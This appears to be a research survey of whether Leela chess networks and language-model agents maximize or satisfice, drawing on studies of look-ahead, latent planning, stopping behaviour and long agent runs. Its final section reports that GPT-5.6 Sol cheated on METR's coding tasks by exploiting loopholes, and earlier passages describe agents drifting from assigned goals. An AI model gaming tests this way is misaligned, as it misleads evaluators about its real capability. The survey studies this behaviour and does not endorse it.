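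loss = − Σ (N(m)/N) · log π(m)

where the sum covers all legal moves. The loss is lowest when the probability of each move equals its share of the visits. The value head's ratings do not appear in the formula, so training never directly penalizes the policy head for disagreeing with them. They matter only through their influence on the search's visits.

Most of the results below come from running the network without search. It processes the position once, and the program plays the move the network rates most probable. Every move takes exactly 15 layers, so the network can't stop early after finding a good move or continue if it hasn't found one. It could therefore resemble a maximizer or a satisficer only in how it ranks moves.

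### Look-ahead along one line of play

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the chess network Leela works out future moves before it chooses one. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They counted the opponent's reply as a move, so the "third move" is the player's second.

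For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and patched activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. In one of the later layers, patching the square where the third move would land had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would have lowered it only to about 37%. The researchers also found that one attention head, a component that copies information between squares, carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A probe trained on the network's activations predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network.

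The network therefore represents part of a plan and uses it to choose its first move. But Jenner and colleagues studied only the best continuation in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several continuations. A network that evaluated one promising move and played it because it rated the continuation as good could produce the same results as one that evaluated five moves and played the best.

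### Looking further, and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe found the seventh move's square more often in the trained network than in an untrained one, but its accuracy was low, so the seventh move seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Which attention head mattered most depended on whether the line ended in checkmate.

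Cruz then tested whether the network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. The network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of one first move made the other more likely. Patching the square of the third move in one line often also made the other line's first move more likely, so the network's choice between the first moves depended partly on what each would lead to.

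This is better evidence of several candidate plans than Jenner and colleagues had, but it doesn't show how the network compares them. Because the policy head's probabilities have to add up to 1, weakening one line would make the other more probable even if the network scored each line separately. Cruz found that in some of these puzzles an attention head carried information back along each line independently, which fits separate scoring.

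A best-of-*n* planner scores a few lines separately and plays the highest-scoring one. However, Cruz selected puzzles in which the network was almost evenly divided, so the puzzles don't show how many lines it examines in ordinary positions. Cruz also says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Reading a policy from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined how the network's choice of move changes from layer to layer. They adapted a method called the logit lens. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy head, which gave a complete set of move probabilities.

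These policies then played each other. The policy read from the input alone had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 after six layers, 1,082 after eleven and 1,670 after fourteen, and reached 2,268 for the full network. Most of the improvement in the second half of the network therefore came from the last few layers.

In a typical position, the network's ranking of moves had little in common with its final ranking until the last few layers. In one puzzle, the most probable move after ten layers was a check that loses the queen. After thirteen layers it was a quiet rook move, and at the end the network gave 88% probability to the correct knight sacrifice.

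An early layer may rank a correct capture first simply because captures are often good, so these rankings don't necessarily show the network comparing candidate moves. A solution that appears and then disappears is evidence of a discarded plan only if the network had computed what would follow from it.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then loses

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct first move was the most probable at some intermediate layer but not at the end. They compared these with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In both sets, they removed any that a weaker network found easy. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the full network to give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, to make sure it could follow the winning line.

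Sandmann and colleagues tested for look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles using the methods of Jenner and colleagues. Patching showed that the third move's square mattered in 85.9% of the puzzles where they could run the test. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

They also cut the single connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's, in 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the solution ranked first just before the last layer. The solution lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other connections in the same attention head. This suggests that the network found the solution by looking ahead in at least some forgotten puzzles. The test is inconclusive for the rest, because the same information may also travel by other paths.

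The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate. In one of them, the player can force mate by capturing with the queen. In the second-to-last layer, this move had a probability of 57% and a pawn advance had 9%. In the last layer, the queen capture had 35.99% and the pawn advance had 36.12%, so the network would play the pawn advance. Yet the value head gave a 99.3% chance of winning after the queen capture and 0.2% after the pawn advance.

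### What the value head's disagreement means

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This figure doesn't measure how often the network passes over moves it rates higher in general, because Sandmann and colleagues selected positions where the policy was wrong and one move was clearly best. Any competent value head would usually rate the correct move higher in such positions. Forgotten puzzles are also fairly rare. The published results imply about 450 in a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. Finding a general rate would require comparing the policy and value heads on positions from ordinary games.

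The two ratings also come from different runs of the network. The researchers got them by playing each move on the board and giving the network the new position, so the network doesn't have these numbers when it chooses. In the original position, neither head's output reflects the win. The value head gives an average chance of winning of 21.6% and rates a loss as more likely than a win. After the correct move, the average is 75.6%.

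Sandmann and colleagues explain the low initial rating with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that the player's own moves lead to:

V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s after m)

*V* is the chance of winning and π(*m*) is the probability that the policy gives to move *m*. The right-hand side averages 23.0% in forgotten puzzles, close to the value head's own 21.6%. The correct move contributes 12.8 percentage points of this, more than half, because it has an average probability of 16.9% and a 75.7% chance of winning. The value head rates the position roughly as if the player would choose moves at random with the policy's probabilities. A rating that assumed the player would choose the best available move would have averaged at least 75.6%.

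### What training asked for

The search that the policy head was trained to imitate almost always found the solutions that the policy head passed over. Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings used to generate the training data. On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to favour the solution.

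A network with limited capacity learns preferences that work well across its training games, but those preferences can fail in rare positions. Measured by the training loss, the policy read just before the last layer was closer to the search's choices than the final policy in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, compared with only 7.3% of solved puzzles. Part of this gap comes from selection, since the forgotten set contains only final errors and the solved set only final successes. But the last layer raises playing strength from 1,670 to 2,268, which shows that it helps far more often than it hurts.

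### Steering the network away from safety

Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with a hand-written evaluation, to find out what the later layers were favouring. The engine gives separate scores for features such as each king's safety and each side's threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the moves it favoured would change these scores. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

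They then changed the network's activations just before the last layer. They used positions from ordinary games to find the direction that would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose this setting. On the set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Pushing in random directions had much smaller effects.

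This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but the intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. In almost all forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive should help whether or not it had already found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues found that features linked to such moves did tend to steer better, but three of their four safety features worked better than expected from this link. They have not identified how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks but ran the steering experiments on only one.

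### Satisficing, safe habits or conflicting evaluations

Satisficing fits these results poorly. A satisficer would keep an acceptable move once it found one, but this network keeps computing after it finds the solution and replaces it, often with a move that isn't good enough. In forgotten puzzles, the network gives an average of 27% of its probability to losing moves, 28% to drawing moves and less than 1% to winning moves other than the solution. A saturating evaluation could make it indifferent between two winning moves, but not between a win and a loss. The network might still apply a threshold to some undiscovered internal score, but none of the three studies provides evidence of one.

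A learned preference for safe moves explains more, because it accounts for the quiet replacements, the shift in the later layers and the effect of steering. It is also compatible with maximizing. Suppose, for illustration, that look-ahead gives a sacrifice 3 points and a quiet move 1, and later layers add 2.5 points to the quiet move because it is safe. The quiet move wins by 3.5 to 3, so the network has chosen the highest total, although that total overrates safety in this position. But the program always plays the most probable move, so choosing the highest total is, by itself, weak evidence of what the network learned.

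The third explanation, that two evaluations conflict, depends on which two are meant. The policy and value heads don't conflict in the puzzle position, because neither detects the win. The evidence is better for a conflict inside the policy, where look-ahead raises the probability of the solution and the last layer lowers it. That conflict is largely the safety explanation in other words. If both influences feed into one ranking of moves, the internal evaluation is their combined result, and the plan that look-ahead supports is only one part of it.

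An experiment could test whether the network trades safety against winning chances or accepts any safe move rated above a threshold. Researchers could collect positions with one safe move and one risky move, both winning, and vary how much better the risky move is. If the network makes a trade-off, it should switch to the risky move once the advantage is large enough. If it uses a threshold, it should keep choosing the safe move regardless of the advantage, as long as the safe move's rating stays above the threshold.

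### Restoring the tree search

When Leela plays as a complete engine, its search can examine the position after each move and so use the ratings that the network lacks when it chooses alone. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest

Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + N(m))

where *Q(m)* is the average value found so far after move *m*, on a scale from −1 to 1, *P(m)* is the policy head's probability for it, and *c* sets how much that probability counts. The policy mainly affects how soon the search tries a move. Suppose *c* is 1.75, and after 32 visits a quiet move with a probability of 60% has had 31 of them and has an average value of 0. A sacrifice with a probability of 5% has had one visit, which returned 0.5. The quiet move scores 0.19 and the sacrifice 0.75, so the search returns to the sacrifice.

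Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten and solved puzzles with different search budgets. They also tested a version whose policy head skipped the last layer, while its value head still used the full network. The table shows how often each version played the correct first move.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, full network | Forgotten puzzles, policy without last layer | Solved puzzles, policy without last layer |
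|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

When the engine searches only one position, it plays the policy's top move, so the full network scores zero on forgotten puzzles by definition. It solves more than half of them with eight positions and nearly all with 2,048, so the last layer makes these puzzles take more search but not impossible to solve. On solved puzzles, the full network is right at least 99.98% of the time at every search budget, and the last layer's advantage almost disappears after 32 positions.

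The search brings the engine closer to maximizing its value estimates. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search, the correct move ended with the highest average value in 99.5% of forgotten puzzles. Unlike a satisficer, the engine stops before using its whole search budget only when no other move can overtake the most visited one, however good or bad that move is. It is still not a global maximizer, because its budget is limited and, like AlphaZero, it plays the most visited move. Programmers wrote this search, so its success is not evidence that the network learned to maximize.

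A stronger search also makes the engine depend more on the value head. The training search failed to favour the solution in 49 forgotten puzzles, although Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in each. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search gave that move few visits.

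## How language-model agents search and when they stop

Leela searches beyond a single forward pass only when programmers put a tree search around it. A language model can extend its own search by writing more reasoning or calling a tool again, and in most agents the model's output also determines when the agent stops searching and acts. The model may also plan inside a single forward pass, before it writes anything. Such a plan leaves traces only in the activations, whereas written reasoning and tool calls show which options the agent considered and when it stopped.

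### Planning before the next word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a strict standard for latent planning, their term for planning within a forward pass. The model must represent a word it will write later, and that representation must both cause the model to write the word (forward planning) and shape the preceding words to fit it (backward planning).

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to output "an" before "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the right article was "a", which is more common, every model output it more than 80% of the time. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest never output it.

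To see how the models did this, the researchers broke their activations into features, most of which stand for a single recognizable concept. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. To test whether the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, the researchers repeated the edits with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, which suggests that much of the influence passes through separate features that select the article.

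Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Given a first line, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so they were planning forward. But the rest of the line was no better suited to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model again, it was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the altered one. The models seldom built a line around its ending, although a few features in the larger ones set up short phrases such as "in the night".

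Ordinary training may put little pressure on models to plan backwards. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", training corrects the prediction and continues from the correct text, so the model never has to finish a sentence it started badly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may put more pressure on it to plan, because early mistakes then affect the rest of the output.

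A plan that researchers can read from a model's activations may still have no effect on its output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe just after the break. When the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The same change had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line.

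### Paths that the model does not take

These experiments examine a single planned word, so they can't show how a model chooses between plans. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for signs of a second candidate plan. They trained small transformers, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 model, to find a path between two points in a graph. Each graph had two correct paths and one incorrect decoy path, and the three shared no intermediate points.

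The researchers compressed the activations from before the model's answer into a short code, and did the same for each path. They then measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other, and calculated

ratio = I(activations; unused correct path) / I(activations; decoy path)

If the model kept only the path it was about to write, the ratio should be close to 1. In models with standard next-word training, it was 7.6 for four-point paths and 1.45 for six-point paths. In models trained to predict several words at once, it was 6.3 and 1.8. These figures cover only problems the model solved.

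The models therefore kept some information about a correct answer that they did not give, but they may not have compared the two answers. The path-finding networks that Saparov and colleagues studied stored which points could be reached from each point, and such a network would hold information about both correct paths without scoring either. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured information, not an internal evaluation. Their two correct paths were also equally long and equally good, so a maximizer would have had no reason to prefer one. Making one path shorter, and then swapping the order in which the prompt lists the two paths' connections, would show whether the model chooses by length or by position.

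### The first offer in a marketplace

In a text-based agent, researchers can control when each option arrives. At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. A shopping agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. Its instructions are to find a business that meets all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price. The researchers scored each purchase as

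utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items.

The agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received. They accepted it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. It accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The order of the search results mattered much less. When three businesses differed only in their place on the list, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often.

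Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer". Their results fit this description, but they measured the agents' choices, not how they scored the offers. If the later proposals were no better than the first, a maximizer would lose nothing by taking the first. An agent could also be maximizing when it paid early if it didn't expect further proposals or expected waiting to leave it worse off.

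The late-option and order-reversal tests would separate these possibilities. Suppose a customer's order costs $12 on average and is worth $24 to the customer. The first two suitable proposals ask for $12 and the third asks for $8, which would raise the utility from $12 to $16. An agent that accepts the first proposal has stopped too soon to get the best one. The experimenter could then send the $8 proposal first to check that the agent accepts it when it doesn't have to wait. In a third version, the agent would receive all the proposals together, with the $8 one still last. If it now chose the $8 proposal, it had previously been stopping early. If it still took the first on the list, it would be favouring a position, which is not satisficing. Raising the first price to $20 would show whether the agent has any threshold, because a satisficer that wanted the average price or better would keep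 looking.

Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues comes closer to testing the search budget. They raised the number of businesses in the search results from three to 100. A maximizer that scored offers correctly should do at least as well with more businesses, but customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but gained nothing from it.

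Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, which makes an early proposal more likely to be bad. When the researchers gave agents only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. An agent that takes the first offer does well if the bad offers have already been removed.

### Reasoning after the choice is settled

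A model that accepts the first offer may still reason at length before each action. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, measured how much of that reasoning affects what the agent does. They tested agents in simulations of online shopping (WebShop) and simple scientific tasks (ScienceWorld). They recorded an agent's reasoning before each action, cut it off at 16-token intervals, and had the model choose an action from each partial text. They counted the reasoning as sufficient from the earliest cut where the model chose the same action as it did with the full text and kept choosing it at every later cut.

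Models often reached that point well before they stopped reasoning, but an early choice could also change. In one example, Qwen3.8-27B was looking for a hoodie and wrote 2,271 tokens before opening a product page. If stopped at 224 tokens, it would have opened the same page, but at 352 and 448 tokens it would have moved on to the next page of results. It had found a candidate, considered looking further and then returned to it. In another example, the model would have selected a shoe size if stopped at 352 tokens, but by 528 it had noticed that the shoes were probably the wrong colour and would have gone back to the search.

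Oh and Lee used these records to train StreamStop, a program to choose when to stop the reasoning. The reward is γ^t if stopping at checkpoint *t* gives the same action as the full reasoning, and zero otherwise. With γ = 0.99, another 16 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the probability of a matching action by at least about 1% of its current value. The table shows the results for γ = 0.99.

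| Environment and model | Success without reasoning | Success with full reasoning | Success with StreamStop | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 13.2% | 43.0% | 42.8% | 42% |
| WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano | 18.3% | 34.5% | 36.3% | 39% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 32.0% | 52.1% | 49.2% | 52% |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.9% | 47.1% | 46.1% | 18% |

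Reasoning clearly helped, but the agents did about as well with much less of it. When its reasoning isn't cut short, a model often continues after its choice has settled. This looks more like a maximizer checking for something better than a satisficer stopping at an acceptable option. But whether a choice has settled can only be determined from the reasoning that follows, so the model had no way to tell at the time that more thinking would change nothing. A model trained without a length penalty would also have little reason to stop promptly, whichever rule it followed.

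StreamStop is a separate program that reads the agents' reasoning through a second, smaller language model, so it provides no evidence about the agents' own stopping rules. Oh and Lee compared each action with the one the model would eventually have taken, which may itself have been wrong. They did not measure how the agents scored their options.

### Searching on after the search has failed

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents reported about their search results with when they stopped searching. The agents answered questions that required two facts, using a search tool on a small set of documents. Each agent could take up to eight actions, and answering counted as one. In some runs, the researchers replaced every search result with an unrelated paragraph. In others, the tool failed at first and then recovered, or began to fail partway through.

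After each result, the researchers asked the model in a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so the question could not affect what the agent did next. Every model whose judgments they recorded called 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it answered 114 of them correctly when the researchers made it answer at that point.

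An agent that stops late will usually have seen many useless results, even if they had nothing to do with its decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | all results so far useless) − P(answer | latest result useless, an earlier one useful)

Δ is positive if a longer run of useless results makes an agent more likely to stop, and zero if the agent stops according to the number of steps. It is negative if the agent tends to answer once it has found something useful. The table gives Δ for four open models. The values in the last column should be positive because the researchers' program forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row.

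| Model | No extra information | Told the budget | Told the budget and a price per search | Forced to stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.33 |

The original prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the researchers added both facts, the three smaller models started to answer, but mostly with their last action. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made about twice as many searches with a failing tool and were no more successful.

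The researchers also changed the penalty for searching without retraining the models, a test that the studies of learned stopping had not run. They told the agents that each search carried a penalty of 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The three smaller models still waited until the deadline to answer. Qwen3-32B's decisions about when to answer depended somewhat on the evidence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 began to answer almost every question regardless of what it had found.

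Neither maximizing nor satisficing predicts the whole pattern. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. An agent that maximized its own estimate would answer whenever answering now looked better. In such cases, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 5% of the time (32 of 595 decisions) and Qwen2.5-7B about 11% (267 of 2,443). These are the estimates the models reported, and they may have acted on some other quantity.

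A satisficer that lowers its aspiration level when good options are scarce, as Simon proposed, would become more likely to stop as useless results accumulated, but the open models did not. The closest match is a satisficer that searches until it finds evidence and answers from memory if time runs out. This could describe the smaller models once they were told the budget, but not the agents that used up all their actions without answering. A simpler explanation is that the models searched out of habit until a stated deadline interrupted them.

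The runs in which the tool recovered serve as a late-option test, because useful evidence appeared only after one to three failures. Qwen3-32B usually searched too long, but in reasoning mode it stopped too early. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model in reasoning mode answered 47% of the questions before it had seen a real result. Both modes use the same weights, so the weights alone do not determine when the model stops.

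The order in which useful and useless results arrive also matters. Δ partly captures this, but none of these runs gave an agent the same results in reverse order. Among the models tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 took some account of repeated failures without being prompted. It still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the researchers' stopping rule would have made it answer.

### Long runs with no natural end

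An agent trying to make software run faster can always look for a higher score, whereas an agent answering a question has nothing left to find once it has the correct answer. *Infrathon* (2026) gave three models 25 software-speed tasks, which ranged from single operations to whole systems for training or running AI models. In runs that had made progress by the halfway point, the median gain after that point was 2.43% for GPT-6 Astra, 2.47% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 10.81% for a Qwen model.

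A satisficer with a modest threshold would have gained nothing in the second half, so these small gains are some evidence that the agents kept searching. But the size of the gains doesn't show how hard the agents were still trying, because even a maximizer gained less and less from each further candidate in the earlier calculations with random plans. Runs on whole systems, which leave more to discover, also took longer to improve than runs on the smaller components called modules. By halfway, 64.2% of runs on systems had reached 90% of their final performance, compared with 93.3% of runs on modules.

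*Infrathon* also compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that each started afresh and together used the same computing time. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with shorter runs on three. Local improvement could explain those three results, since a fresh start can help an agent that is stuck on one design, but with so few runs per task, luck could also explain them. The scores come from the benchmark, so we can't tell from them what either agent used to compare its designs.

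Continuing to search can also be a mistake. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on long simulated tasks, based on biology and economics, in which the goal was to keep quantities in balance. An animal needs enough food, for example, but more is not always better. In some runs, the models drifted into pushing one quantity ever higher. In a forum summary, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta conclude that the old worry about agents that maximize without limit clearly applies to language models. They add that the failures began at different times but then usually followed a typical pattern.

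The timing is hard to explain if the model was maximizing that quantity all along, because it should have neglected the balance from the start. Its internal evaluation might have changed during the run, but the researchers inferred maximizing from the models' actions and did not measure an evaluation. A model may also just repeat itself. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of whether agents keep to their goals, found that agents could stay faithful to a goal under pressure by matching the pattern of their earlier responses. In a harder version, the agents pursued profit first and then had to switch to reducing emissions. All of them except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially from the new goal, sometimes by doing nothing.

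A model that merely repeats its recent actions would look like a maximizer if those actions had all raised the same quantity. An experimenter could distinguish repetition from maximizing by editing the record of past actions while leaving the current state unchanged. The edit should change what the model does next if it copies its recent actions, but not if it scores the state. A milder test would reverse the order of the recorded actions, provided that they still led to the same state.

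### Choices that match a fitted score

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measures language models' preferences more directly. The researchers ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, and they calculate the utilities that best account for its choices. They then check how often the model picks the highest-utility outcome in other decisions. They conclude that language models have coherent value systems, and also look for representations of these utilities inside the models.

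A high rate of agreement would show that the model's preferences carry over from one kind of question to another, but it would be weaker evidence of maximizing. Suppose each question has five possible outcomes and a satisficer accepts either of the best two, taking whichever it considers first. If the order is random, it will choose the best outcome 50% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance. To rule out satisficing, researchers would have to check whether the remaining choices go to the second-best outcome and whether they change with the order.

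A fitted utility may summarize a model's choices even if the model didn't use it to make them, just as a ranking of acceptable plans matched the satisficer's choices. If researchers found the same utility in the model's activations, it would still be only a candidate for the internal evaluation until they showed that changing it there changed the model's choice.

### When cheating counts as success

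In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

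Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. It normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable.

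Cheating on a task that can only be passed or failed doesn't show that a model is maximizing its score, because a satisficer that aims to pass has the same reason to cheat as a maximizer. The satisficer may even cheat more readily if the loophole is the first thing it finds that works. The two estimates show how much the measured result depends on whether cheating counts, but not what GPT-5.6 Sol was evaluating when it cheated or whether it had an honest solution available.

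A late-option test could also help here. The experimenter would reveal a loophole only after the agent had finished an honest solution that passes. On a pass-or-fail task, an agent that scored only the test result would gain nothing from the loophole, whether it maximized or satisficed. The task would therefore need an open-ended score, such as a program's speed, and a loophole that raised it further. A maximizer of measured speed would use the loophole, while a satisficer whose program was already fast enough by its own standard would submit the honest version.
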